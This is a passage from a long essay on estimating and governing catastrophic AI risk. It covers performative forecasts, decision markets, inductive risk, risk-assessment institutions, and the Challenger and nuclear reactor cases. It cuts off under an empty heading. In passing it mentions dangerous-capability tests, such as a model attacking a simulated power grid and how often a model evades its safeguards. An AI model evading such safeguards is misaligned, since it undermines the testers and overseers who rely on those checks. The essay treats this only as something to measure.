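In 2020, machine-learning researchers began studying predictions that influence what they predict, under the name "performative prediction". For example, drivers soon fill a road that a traffic app reports as empty. One question the researchers ask is whether a forecaster who keeps correcting her figure will reach one that matches the risk it produces. She will if the response to her forecasts is weak enough. The gradual regulator above responds too strongly, so a forecast of 6% makes the risk 3%, a forecast of 3% makes it 6%, and her figure keeps alternating between the two. If full measures cut the risk only to 4.5%, her forecasts would go from 8% to 4.5%, then 6.25%, then 5.4%, and settle near 5.7%.

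Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can stay calibrated however abruptly people respond, if she can choose her forecasts partly at random. Against the regulator with a 5% threshold, she could publish 5% three times in seven and just under 5% the other four. The risk would be 1% after the first forecast and 8% after the second, which averages exactly 5%. Anyone who rounded her forecasts and compared them with events would find them perfectly calibrated. Yet she would be deciding at random whether the public got protection, and the average risk would be five times what it needed to be. Perdomo warns that calibrated forecasts can be this bad. The method also depends on feedback from repeated outcomes, which a catastrophe doesn't provide.

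Rewarding forecasters for accuracy can discourage honesty when their forecasts affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that the report with the best expected score then generally differs from what the forecaster believes. With the gradual regulator, the consistent forecast of 4.5% has an expected Brier penalty of 0.043. Publishing 8% lowers the expected penalty to 0.015, because the regulator then takes full measures, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

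In that case the exaggeration makes people safer, but only by luck. A forecaster who could bring about a risk of either 40% or 90%, and would report it correctly, expects a penalty of 0.24 for the first and 0.09 for the second, so she scores better when the risk is higher. Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that bring the best report as close as one likes to a consistent forecast, but only for questions with two possible outcomes and forecasters with limited influence.

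### One estimate for each action

The estimator can avoid this problem by publishing a conditional estimate for each available action, such as 8% if the regulator does nothing and 1% if it imposes strict rules. Neither figure becomes wrong when the regulator reads it. The regulator can also compare the two to see how much strict rules would reduce the risk. If the figures were 8% and 7.5%, AI would look just as dangerous without strict rules, but the rules would hardly be worth imposing.

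A workable question specifies what one decider does and leaves the forecaster to predict what everyone else does. "Doing nothing" then means that this decider takes no action, not that nobody takes precautions. Companies have commercial reasons to make their systems controllable, and courts, insurers and foreign governments will also respond to events. The estimate still relies on guesses about other deciders, but not about the one reading it.

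Governments are more likely to restrict AI when it looks dangerous, so a forecaster may reasonably treat news of a coming restriction as evidence that something has gone wrong. Suppose AI is equally likely to be very dangerous, with a 20% risk of catastrophe, or fairly safe, with a 2% risk, and that restrictions halve the risk either way. If governments impose them in 80% of the dangerous cases and 20% of the safe ones, the risk is 8.2% with restrictions and 5.6% without. A reader could wrongly conclude from these figures that restrictions increase the risk. Estimators should be asked to hold the evidence fixed and compare the risk if the government restricts AI with the risk if it does not.

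 This comparison isolates the effect of the decision itself.

### Scoring forecasts about actions nobody took

Once the regulator has imposed strict rules, nobody will find out whether 8% was the right estimate of the risk if it had done nothing. An estimator who wants strict rules for her own reasons can therefore say 30%, knowing that the regulator will act and nobody will be able to test her estimate.

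Forecasters with no stake in the decision also have a reason to mislead. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which forecasters trade predictions about each possible action. The decider picks the action with the best forecast, and the market cancels all bets on the others. The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm later showed that such a market does not reward honesty.

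*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market forecast is a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last forecaster to trade agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If she says so, the company picks wind, and she earns nothing because she didn't improve the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, which she believes is the worse investment, and her correction to the solar forecast earns her an expected 2/9 of a point.

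Othman and Sandholm proved that no decider who always takes the action with the best forecast can give an expert a strict reason to be honest about every action. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, showed that a suitable score exists if every action always has some chance of being chosen, and Chen and colleagues later proved that a decision market cannot do without that condition. Their score is

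payment = ordinary score ÷ chance of choosing the action taken

When the regulator picks an action that had probability q, the forecaster receives S/q, where S is her score for that action's forecast. Each action therefore adds S to her expected payment, so she expects the same total as if the regulator had tried every action and scored each forecast. Chen and colleagues compare the regulator to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every question if any of them might be marked and those less likely to be marked count for more.

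Randomising without this correction can make matters worse. In one example from Chen and Kash, the market gives two actions an 80% and a 70% chance of success. A trader who agrees with both figures does best by changing each to 75%, so the decider can no longer tell from the market which action is more likely to succeed.

### Why nobody would leave a catastrophe to chance

If the regulator chooses an action 1% of the time, the payment for that action is multiplied by 100, so a $10,000 penalty becomes $1 million. The regulator would also have to be willing to carry out the action. If the 8% and 1% are risks of human extinction, a 1% chance of doing nothing adds 0.07 percentage points to the risk, or about 5.6 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. Cutting the chance to one in a million reduces that to 560 expected deaths but multiplies the payment by a million.

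No government would let a lottery choose its policy in order to score a forecast. If the lottery told it to do nothing, it would probably draw again, and forecasters who foresaw that would have no reason to be careful when estimating the risk of doing nothing. Chen and colleagues themselves call a commitment to follow the lottery "possibly noncredible". According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), forecasters don't need to know the exact odds, but they do need to trust that every action has some chance of being chosen.

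A decider who consults a single expert doesn't need honest estimates for every action. Chen and Kash describe scoring rules that give the expert an incentive to be honest about the action the decider takes, though not about the others. Alternatively, the decider can ask her only for a recommendation and pay her according to the outcome, as a company might offer an adviser a share of the profit. Neither method requires the decider to choose an action by lottery. But the decider has to trust one person's judgement, and after an extinction nobody could pay or penalise her.

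The expected harm from randomising is the chance of taking the worse action multiplied by the harm that action adds. This is acceptable when the options are nearly equal, mistakes are small and reversible, and results arrive soon. An agency that oversees 500 low-risk AI services but has staff to audit only 100 could pick those 100 at random, and ask forecasters how many incidents to expect from each service with and without an audit. It would multiply the forecasters' scores by 5 for audited services and by 1.25 for the others. Random selection would also let the agency compare the two groups without worrying that it had audited the services that already looked dangerous.

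Simulations suggest that such a scheme can work. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) gave computer programs private clues about the contents of two urns and scored their forecasts after a decider opened one. When the decider randomised, the programs quickly learned to report accurately. When it always opened the more promising urn, the programs learned to manipulate the decider, although its choices were often still surprisingly good. A regulator that can't randomise may therefore still get useful advice, but this isn't guaranteed.

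Another option is to score forecasts of something that will become known whatever the decider does. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes forecasting observable proxies for each action's consequences, so that the decider can always take the best action. For AI, a proxy might be how often a model evades its safeguards in next month's tests, if those tests will go ahead with or without a licence. The forecasters would have good reason to be honest about the tests, but someone would still have to judge what the results imply about the risk of catastrophe.

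### The pace of progress is not a policy

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimates the risk of catastrophe under slow and rapid AI progress, but a legislator can't choose the pace of progress, only vote for a law that might change it. If a forecaster puts the risk by 2050 at 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress, a law that would cut the chance of rapid progress from 40% to 20% seems to lower the risk from 2.6% to 1.8%.

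That sum assumes that the law affects only the pace of progress. A law that required better safety tests could lower the risk without slowing anything, while one that held back only careful companies could raise it. The risk may also depend on whether progress is slow because AI is hard to build or because a government has forbidden a step that developers already know how to take.

The panel's ninth wave had separate questions about catastrophe and about government restrictions on AI releases. The Delphi study of 24 risks came closer to estimating risk under a given policy, since experts compared business as usual with practical precautions, but it left the precautions vague. A member of Congress voting on Sanders and Casar's proposed pause would need one estimate of the risk if the bill passes and another if it fails, and neither survey provides them.

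## Value judgements inside a risk figure, and attempts to keep assessment apart from decision

Even if a legislator gets estimates of the risk with and without a law, she still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. In practice, estimators often have to make value judgements of their own before they can report anything, so they can't always supply the facts and leave the values to her.

### When tests "rule out" a danger

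Imagine that an outside evaluator is testing whether a company's AI model can break into a power grid's control system without human help. The model makes 50 attempts on a simulated network and clearly fails in 47. In the other three it reaches the control system, but the simulation crashes before the model can do anything there. The company wants to know whether the tests rule out the dangerous ability.

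The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't decide whether to accept a hypothesis from the evidence alone. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

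For the power grid, let p be the evaluator's probability that the model has the ability. Let M be the cost of missing a real danger and F the cost of a false alarm, such as months of needless delay. Ruling the ability out has the lower expected cost if

p × M < (1 − p) × F, which means p < F ÷ (F + M)

An evaluator who thinks a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm should rule the ability out only if p is below 1%, while one who thinks it is four times as bad should rule it out if p is below 20%. If both put p at 10%, they will give the company opposite answers, although they agree about everything the tests showed. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk", and they call Rudner's reasoning the argument from inductive risk.

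### Reporting the probability instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should neither accept nor reject hypotheses. Suppose a laboratory has tested a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor wants to give it to children and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence may be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so no single verdict suits both. Applying the stricter standard to both would be wrong for the vet. The laboratory should therefore give both the same probability that the batch is free of live virus, and each can weigh it against the harm a mistake would do.

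On this view, the evaluator should report 10% and never use the words "rule out". That would suit AI well, because one test result can inform very different decisions. A company might offer the model only through its own website, where it can withdraw the model after a mistake, or publish it for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall it. A 10% chance that the model can attack power grids might be tolerable under the first plan but not the second.

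Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that anyone who states that the probability is 10% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 10%, and so still makes a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that it is not a scientist's job to accept hypotheses, including hypotheses about probabilities. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, concludes that Rudner's defenders have still not refuted Jeffrey.

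Jeffrey's answer works better for a private belief than for a published figure. An evaluator can have a 10% degree of belief without accepting any hypothesis about it. But she has to decide when to stop testing and publish. Another month of tests might move her estimate to 2% or 40%, and whether 10% is firm enough to publish depends on what people will do with it. Parker sets out this argument, without fully endorsing it, in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*: every estimate of uncertainty is itself uncertain, and a scientist who offers one implies that the remaining doubt is unimportant.

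Jeffrey conceded that his view had "great difficulties". It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and it doesn't resemble ordinary science, where textbooks print the laws of electromagnetism without their probabilities.

Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion on practical grounds, including the format in which advisers have to report. For example, an adviser may think that the probability is somewhere between 5% and 15%, but have to report it as either "low" (below 10%) or "medium" (10% or more). Neither category matches her belief, so to choose one she has to consider whether it would be worse to hide a danger or to raise a false alarm.

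### Choices that come before the number

Other value judgements come earlier, while researchers are collecting and classifying the evidence. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) gives the example of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats, and regulators came to rely on its slides of female rats' livers. A pathologist re-examined the slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven more did so in 1990 at the paper industry's request. The three readings of the same slides produced different tumour counts. The seven pathologists couldn't always agree, so they settled doubtful cases by majority vote. Their results led the state of Maine to relax its rules on dioxins.

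A pathologist who calls every doubtful slide healthy will miss some cancers, and calling them all cancerous will exaggerate the danger. Not telling pathologists which rats had received dioxin would help, but at the two higher doses the livers showed visible signs of poisoning, which could reveal that those rats had been dosed.

The three crashed attempts on the power grid are like the doubtful slides. If the evaluator counts them as failures, the model never succeeded, and the usual 95% upper limit on its success rate is about 6%. If she counts them as successes, the upper limit is about 15%. The 95% level is also only a convention, and a 99% level would raise the 6% limit to about 9%.

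Toxicologists also disagreed about whether dioxin has a safe dose. The rats on the lowest dose did not have significantly more tumours than those given none, but Douglas points out that with only 50 rats in each group, the study could not have detected an increase of one percentage point. Similarly, a model that succeeds in 1% of its attempts has about a 60% chance of failing 50 times in a row, yet a criminal who ran it 1,000 times would almost certainly get in. Fifty failures could mean that the model lacks the ability or that the test was too small to reveal it. A two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million, but repeating a software test is usually much cheaper, so evaluators can often reduce both kinds of error before they have to choose between them.

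None of this entitles evaluators to report whatever suits their values. Douglas thinks values may affect how much evidence a claim needs, but may not replace evidence. For example, not wanting the company to lose money gives an evaluator no reason to believe that its model is harmless.

Parker thinks philosophers sometimes exaggerate how many of these choices involve social values. Eric Winsberg argued that climate models contain decades of value-laden choices whose effects nobody can now untangle. Parker replies that many choices may have had practical reasons, such as a team already having the computer code for one physical process and not for another. Murray and colleagues may also have had practical reasons for basing their cybercrime models largely on a language model's answers, and need not have preferred one kind of error to the other. But whatever their reasons, a decider needs to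 know that those answers were often lower than the human experts'.

### Can careful wording keep values out?

The philosopher Gregor Betz argues that scientists can avoid these value judgements by hedging their claims until the claims are beyond reasonable doubt. The evaluator could write that the model completed no attacks in 50 attempts, that three attempts ended in a crash, and that its success rate would be 6% if those three had succeeded. She can be practically certain of all this, so she has no serious risk of error to weigh. Betz wants such advice because he thinks that, in a democracy, elected politicians should choose society's goals and experts should tell them only how to achieve those goals.

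His main example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which attaches a degree of likelihood to many of its findings. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* replies that even the IPCC has to translate its claims for its readers. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue that scientific enquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. Hedging involves one such trade-off, because a scientist who says less makes fewer mistakes but is also less useful. A government can do little with the statement that a model may or may not be able to attack the grid. If an evaluator reports her findings carefully but gives no verdict of "passed" or "failed", the company's press office may supply one.

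But leaving these judgements to evaluators is unattractive too. *A (Consequence-Oriented) critique of the argument from inductive risk* (2025) objects that scientists are not well placed to make social decisions. An expert in network security has no special insight into how many months of delay are justified to prevent a blackout, and nobody elected her to decide.

A reasonable compromise is for the decider to say in advance which error would be worse, and for the evaluator to show how the result changes with each debatable choice. This takes two lines for the crashed attempts but is much harder in a large risk model, where ten choices with two options each produce 1,024 combinations. The estimator then has to use judgement again to pick which combinations to show.

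### Separating assessors from managers

Governments faced this problem long before AI. In the early 1980s, critics accused American agencies of adjusting their estimates of cancer risk to fit the rules they wanted. The US National Research Council responded with *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), usually called the Red Book. It distinguished risk assessment, estimating how large a danger is, from risk management, deciding what to do about it. An assessor finds out whether a substance causes harm, how the harm increases with the dose, and how much of the substance people encounter, then combines the answers into a description of the risk. A manager considers that description alongside costs, the law and politics.

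The Red Book said agencies should keep risk assessment distinct from regulatory decisions, but it advised against moving assessment to a separate organisation, because assessors and regulators need to talk to each other. It also acknowledged that assessors use judgement to fill gaps in the data, and recommended written guidelines for doing so.

The European Union went further after the crisis over BSE, or "mad cow disease". In 1989 a British scientific committee judged that the risk to humans was remote, but warned that the implications would be extremely serious if it was wrong. Officials repeated the reassurance far more often than the warning. The ministry in charge was also responsible for protecting farmers' interests. In March 1996 the British government announced that BSE had probably infected people. The human form of the disease has killed 178 people in Britain. In 2002 the EU created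 the European Food Safety Authority to assess risks and publish its findings, and left decisions to the European Commission and national governments.

This arrangement protects assessors from pressure. A minister who dislikes a finding can't quietly rewrite it, and everyone can see if he ignores it.

AI developers mostly work without such a separation. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that the EU's AI Act largely relies on them to evaluate their own models. The essay cites the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who concluded that companies lack the independence to monitor themselves and are relatively weak on "normative expertise", or knowledge about questions of value. Guidance for American federal agencies, however, recommends that the staff who test an AI system should not be those who developed it.

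### What separation costs

Assessors who have little contact with deciders may answer the wrong question. An evaluator might show that a model can't attack the power grid on its own when the government needed to know whether it could help skilled criminals do so. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay gives the example of New Orleans, where the authorities responded to Hurricane Katrina by concentrating on the levees that had failed and building a $14.5 billion flood-control system. But weak public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths, so even a sound study of the levees could not have shown how to prevent them all.

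The National Research Council returned to this problem in *Understanding Risk* (1996), concluding that a clear summary can't make up for analysing the wrong question. Officials, scientists and the people affected should therefore agree on the question at the start and revisit it as results come in. For AI, this would give the public a say before anyone designed a test. It would also give companies, which can afford to send staff to every meeting, more chances to steer the questions towards tests they expect to pass.

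Separation can also hide value judgements in the assessors' standard assumptions. *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* (2023) calls the value-freedom of risk assessment a façade that scientists and policymakers maintain by pretending that only managers need to consider consequences. For instance, American regulators assume that chemicals which damage DNA have no safe dose. They have good biological reasons for this assumption, but where the evidence is unclear, it also favours public health over the costs to industry. *The Use of Science in Policy-Making*, an earlier study of dioxin research, concludes that the regulatory process has to change to allow for such judgements.

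Cautious assumptions compound when an estimate has several steps. Suppose an AI catastrophe requires three steps, and the best estimate for each is 20%, given the ones before it. The overall risk is then 0.8%. An assessor who cautiously uses 40% for each step will report 6.4%, eight times as high. A regulator who doesn't know the figure is already cautious may add her own safety margin and be much stricter than she intended. An assessor who erred low and used 10% would report only 0.1%. Assessors should therefore publish their best estimate alongside any cautious one.

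Finally, separating assessment from decision can leave nobody responsible for the decision. A minister can say that he followed the science, while the scientists say that they only gave advice. A company might say that an outside evaluator cleared its model, while the evaluator says that it only ran some tests. Neither would then admit that it had decided a 10% chance of a dangerous ability was small enough.

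Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, raised this concern about the first version of Anthropic's scaling policy, published in 2023, which used test results to sort models into safety levels. She wanted a way to hold developers responsible for putting a dangerous model in too low a level. She also suggested considering a wider safety margin, so that a model would go into a higher level even if its estimated risk was below the usual threshold. That would mean more false alarms and fewer missed dangers, but the preference would be stated in a public policy rather than left to whoever classified the crashed attempts.

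### When figures become words

A careful estimate can lose much of its meaning if someone replaces the number with a word before it reaches the decider. The IPCC tried to prevent this by giving its terms fixed meanings, such as a probability below 10% for "very unlikely". Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers from a university community to read 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, a few of them altered, and estimate the probability the writers had in mind. Some saw only the words, some could also open a table of the official meanings, and others saw a numerical range beside the term in every sentence.

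| Term | Official meaning | Median estimate without numbers in the sentence | Median estimate with numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence included no numbers, the volunteers' median estimate for "very unlikely" was the same as for "unlikely" and more than three times the official maximum. A quarter of the volunteers thought "very likely" meant less than 70%. The table of meanings helped only slightly. Including numbers in the sentence helped more, but 41% of the best estimates still fell outside the official ranges.

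Some of the sentences were confusing. One said it was very unlikely that heatwaves would *not* become more frequent, and a reader who missed the "not" would have given a high probability. But Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, so double negatives probably don't explain the whole result.

AI companies use similar words without an agreed scale. Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report called one risk "very low, but not fully negligible". One legislator might read that as 5% and another as one in a million. The phrase may also be harder to interpret than "very unlikely", because people often use "risk" to mean a mixture of a harm's probability and severity. Nobody can calculate a Brier score for "very low", so an estimator who uses only words can never build a record of calibration.

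Using the IPCC's likelihood scale would not be enough for extinction risk. Its lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%. In a population of 8 billion, a 0.9% risk of human extinction amounts to 72 million expected deaths and a one-in-a-billion risk to eight, but both would get the same label.

Describing a risk in words can show readers that the evidence doesn't support a precise number, and it lets experts who disagree sign the same report. Budescu and colleagues recommend giving both a word and a range of numbers, with a wider range where the evidence is weaker. They also recommend defining the event precisely, since readers can disagree about what counts as a "large" change as well as about how likely it is. For AI, "very low (0.01% to 1% by 2030)" would still express plenty of doubt, and the legislator who assumed 5% would see that her figure was too high.

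### Who sets the acceptable level

Jeffrey illustrates a rational decision with a man who wants to skate on a frozen lake and thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break. If getting wet would be as bad as skating would be good, he should skate. The skater takes that risk only for himself, but a company that releases a dangerous AI model also puts everyone else at risk, so its own view of the stakes can't settle whether the risk is acceptable.

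Companies have nevertheless made some of these judgements. The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy gave "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" as examples of a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh objects that the policy included no rigorous justification for these numbers. She sees the choice as partly a question of who has the authority to put a value on human life, and warns that a developer could argue for a higher threshold to escape stricter rules.

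Surveys so far are little guide to how much risk the public would accept, because they mostly measure how likely or worrying people think a catastrophe is. In American polling from 2023, about 70% of adults wanted the government to regulate AI the way it regulates medicines, although 72% worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. People may want a regulator because they think the risk is large, or because they think even a small risk is too much.

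Research on other hazards suggests that no single number would capture how much risk the public will accept. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that people accept risks about 1,000 times higher when they choose them, as in skiing, than when others impose them. He inferred this from people's behavior, but they may have tolerated some dangers only because they had no choice or didn't know about them. If the pattern holds for AI, people who choose to use it may accept far more risk from it than people who don't.

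When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public how likely extinction was, the answers depended heavily on the format of the question. Asking directly for an acceptable chance of extinction would probably run into the same problem. A better survey might describe two policies, with the benefits, delays and risks of each, and ask people to choose between them. It would also have to include people outside the United States, since most of those at risk from American companies' models can't vote for the politicians who regulate them.

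## Space shuttles and nuclear reactors: estimates that could later be checked

Risk estimates for NASA's space shuttle and the world's commercial nuclear reactors can be compared with what happened, which is not yet possible for estimates of AI catastrophe. In both cases one group estimated the risk and another acted on it. The shuttles and reactors then ran for decades, and both had disasters.

### What engineers and managers believed

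On 28 January 1986 a rubber seal failed in one of the space shuttle Challenger's two booster rockets. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

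NASA flew 135 shuttle missions before retiring the fleet in 2011, and lost two shuttles, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003. That is one loss per 68 flights, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, as the engineers estimated, the chance of exactly two losses would have been 24%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been less than one in a million. Two losses were therefore about 260,000 times more likely under the engineers' estimate than under the lower one.

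Feynman asked the engineers for their estimates after the accident, so they had hindsight. The 110 flights that followed are a fairer test of those estimates. NASA lost one of these flights, close to what a 1 in 100 risk implies, although it had redesigned the boosters before they resumed.

The record of the shuttle's main engines supports the engineers less well. In a lecture, Feynman (1987) described asking three engineers and their manager to write down the chance that the engines would make a flight fail. The engineers all wrote about 1 in 200. The manager, who had also trained as an engineer, wrote that he could not quantify it, but said 1 in 100,000 when Feynman pressed him. Engineers at the company that built the engines said 1 in 10,000, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. So the estimates varied with the estimator's job, even among people trained as engineers. No shuttle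 was ever lost to a main engine failure, which favours the manager's figure over the engineers' by about 2 to 1. That is weak evidence, and weaker still because NASA kept improving the engines.

NASA's later analysis suggests that even the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was too optimistic for the early flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used a risk model that drew on 30 years of flights to estimate the risk at each stage. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives Hamlin's results as 1 in 12 for the first flight and 1 in 10 soon afterwards. At 1 in 10, NASA had only an 8% chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss, as it did. But the flight record can't confirm the higher estimate, because the probability of exactly one loss in 25 flights is about 20% whether the risk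 per flight is 1 in 10 or 1 in 100.

### How the figure shrank on its way up

Louis Ullian, the officer responsible for public safety during launches, had to decide whether the shuttle needed explosive charges so controllers could destroy it if it was falling on a city. He found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed, and lowered his estimate for the shuttle to about 1 in 100 to allow for NASA's extra care. Senior managers told him the charges were unnecessary because the risk was 1 in 100,000.

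NASA also needed formal risk studies because it planned to launch space probes carrying plutonium. Jones recounts in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that the first study found a failure rate of about 1 in 40 for the type of booster involved, but NASA "decided to assume" a much lower one. An interagency panel, with members from NASA, the Energy Department and the Pentagon, advised the White House on these launches. It settled on 1 in 1,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed*. Its chairmen testified that they could not "stretch" the data any further towards NASA's figure.

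| Source, before the accident | Chance that a booster fails |
|---|---|
| Record of earlier solid-fuel rockets | 1 in 25 to 1 in 40 |
| Range safety officer | 1 in 100 |
| Interagency safety panel | 1 in 1,000 |
| NASA's assumption in the first study | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA's own safety analysis | 1 in 100,000 |

NASA's chief engineer told Congress that 1 in 100,000 was a "design objective" that NASA had reached by engineering judgement, but NASA was using it as a measurement. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, add that NASA required its analysts to treat its experts' opinions as data. Using 1 in 100,000 for the boosters, the analysts calculated a risk of one in several thousand for the whole shuttle. After the accident, an independent study estimated the whole-shuttle risk at 1 in 78.

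Feynman suggested that the managers may have given their figure to reassure the government and keep its funding, or that they may have believed it because they hardly talked to their engineers. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose work Jones summarises, blamed mistakes more than misconduct. NASA had seen hot gas damage the booster seals on flight after flight, and came to accept the damage as normal because the shuttles kept returning. Its procedures also required quantitative data to cancel a launch, so an engineer's worry about cold weather was not enough.

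Officials treated damage to a seal as evidence of safety. On an earlier flight, gas had eroded a seal to a third of its radius. Experiments suggested that a seal would fail only if the damage were three times as deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The designers had intended the beam not to crack at all, so the bridge has no safety factor.

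A later analysis cited by Paté-Cornell and Dillon found that near misses before Challenger could have pointed to a much higher risk than NASA believed. The shuttle programme's manager, however, said in 2011 that there had been "no way to know at the time" how high the early risk was, in a Florida Today report that collectSPACE reposted. A rough calculation shows how near misses could have indicated a higher risk. *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report* (Johnson, 2012) lists gas-sealing problems in the boosters on 14 of the 24 flights before Challenger. Suppose an analyst starts by thinking that one such problem in 100 destroys a shuttle, and gives that belief as much weight as 100 past cases. After 14 harmless problems, she lowers her estimate to 1 in 114. Since 14 flights in 24 have a problem, the risk per flight is about 1 in 195, roughly 500 times the managers'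 figure of 1 in 100,000. Her answer depends heavily on where she starts, but to get down to the managers' figure she would have to believe that only one problem in 58,000 is fatal.

NASA's distrust of risk analysis had begun with an estimate that overstated the risk. An analysis for the Apollo Moon landings put the chance of success below 5%. The head of NASA thought that such numbers "could do irreparable harm" and stopped the analysis. Jones blames this decision for the shuttle's dangerous design. Paté-Cornell and Dillon point out that the analysts had used cautious figures for the spacecraft's parts, which made the total far too pessimistic, and that Apollo's success then discredited the whole method.

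Some parts of NASA fooled themselves about the shuttle's risks, but Feynman found the checking of its flight software excellent. A separate group tested each program as a sceptical customer would, and everyone treated an error at that stage as serious. Managers had recently suggested cutting these tests to save money.

### Fault trees and event trees

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had few accidents to count when it tried to estimate the risk from reactors. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) therefore estimated the risk from the probabilities of smaller failures, as the causal models of AI misuse now do. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Stephen Hanauer, an official who had agreed to the idea of a study, asked beforehand, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

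An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. Each path ends in a safe shutdown or some degree of damage. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one safety system to the combinations of faults that could cause it. The fault trees supply the probabilities for the event tree's branches.

Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for 1,000 years, or 100 reactors for ten). Emergency cooling then fails if both of its pumps fail or if the power supply they share fails. Each pump has a 1 in 100 chance of failing and the power supply 1 in 1,000. Small chances of alternative faults roughly add:

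chance that cooling fails ≈ (1/100 × 1/100) + 1/1,000 = 0.0011

The core therefore melts by this route about once in 900,000 reactor-years. An analyst who forgot that the pumps share a power supply would estimate once in 10 million. If confused operators also switch the cooling off after one in 50 bursts, the true figure is about once in 47,000. Nearly all the difficulty is in remembering what to include in the tree.

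### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

WASH-1400 put the chance of a core melt in an American reactor at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Critics attacked its data and its comparisons with other risks so fiercely that the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, backed the method, calling fault trees and event trees the best tool available where there was enough data. They could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but Lewis said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that the group was sure the study had "greatly understated the uncertainty".

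For a decision-maker, an error in the stated uncertainty can matter as much as an error in the estimate itself. If the estimate is 1 in 20,000, a true rate of 1 in 1,000 is possible if the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 50, but not if it could be wrong by a factor of five at most.

The reviewers also criticised the study for evading valid objections, and found the report so unclear that outsiders had trouble checking it. According to an NRC history, they complained that the executive summary's "soothing tones" ignored the uncertainty. Most politicians and journalists would have read only the summary. The NRC disowned the summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable.

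The nuclear industry's side disagreed about the direction of the error. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that WASH-1400 had most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12, and could not have understated it by as much as a factor of four. It also found the error ranges too small by a factor of 13, which seems similar to what Lewis had said. *WASH-1400* (1981), a journal article comparing the study with operating experience, cited an industry report's view that the ranges were perhaps understated, but not necessarily "greatly".

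In March 1979, two months after the NRC withdrew its support, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and operator error as important causes of core melts, and both contributed to the accident. The accident made the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 look less accurate, but it also increased support for the method, because official inquiries then called for more use of risk analysis.

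### Counting core melts

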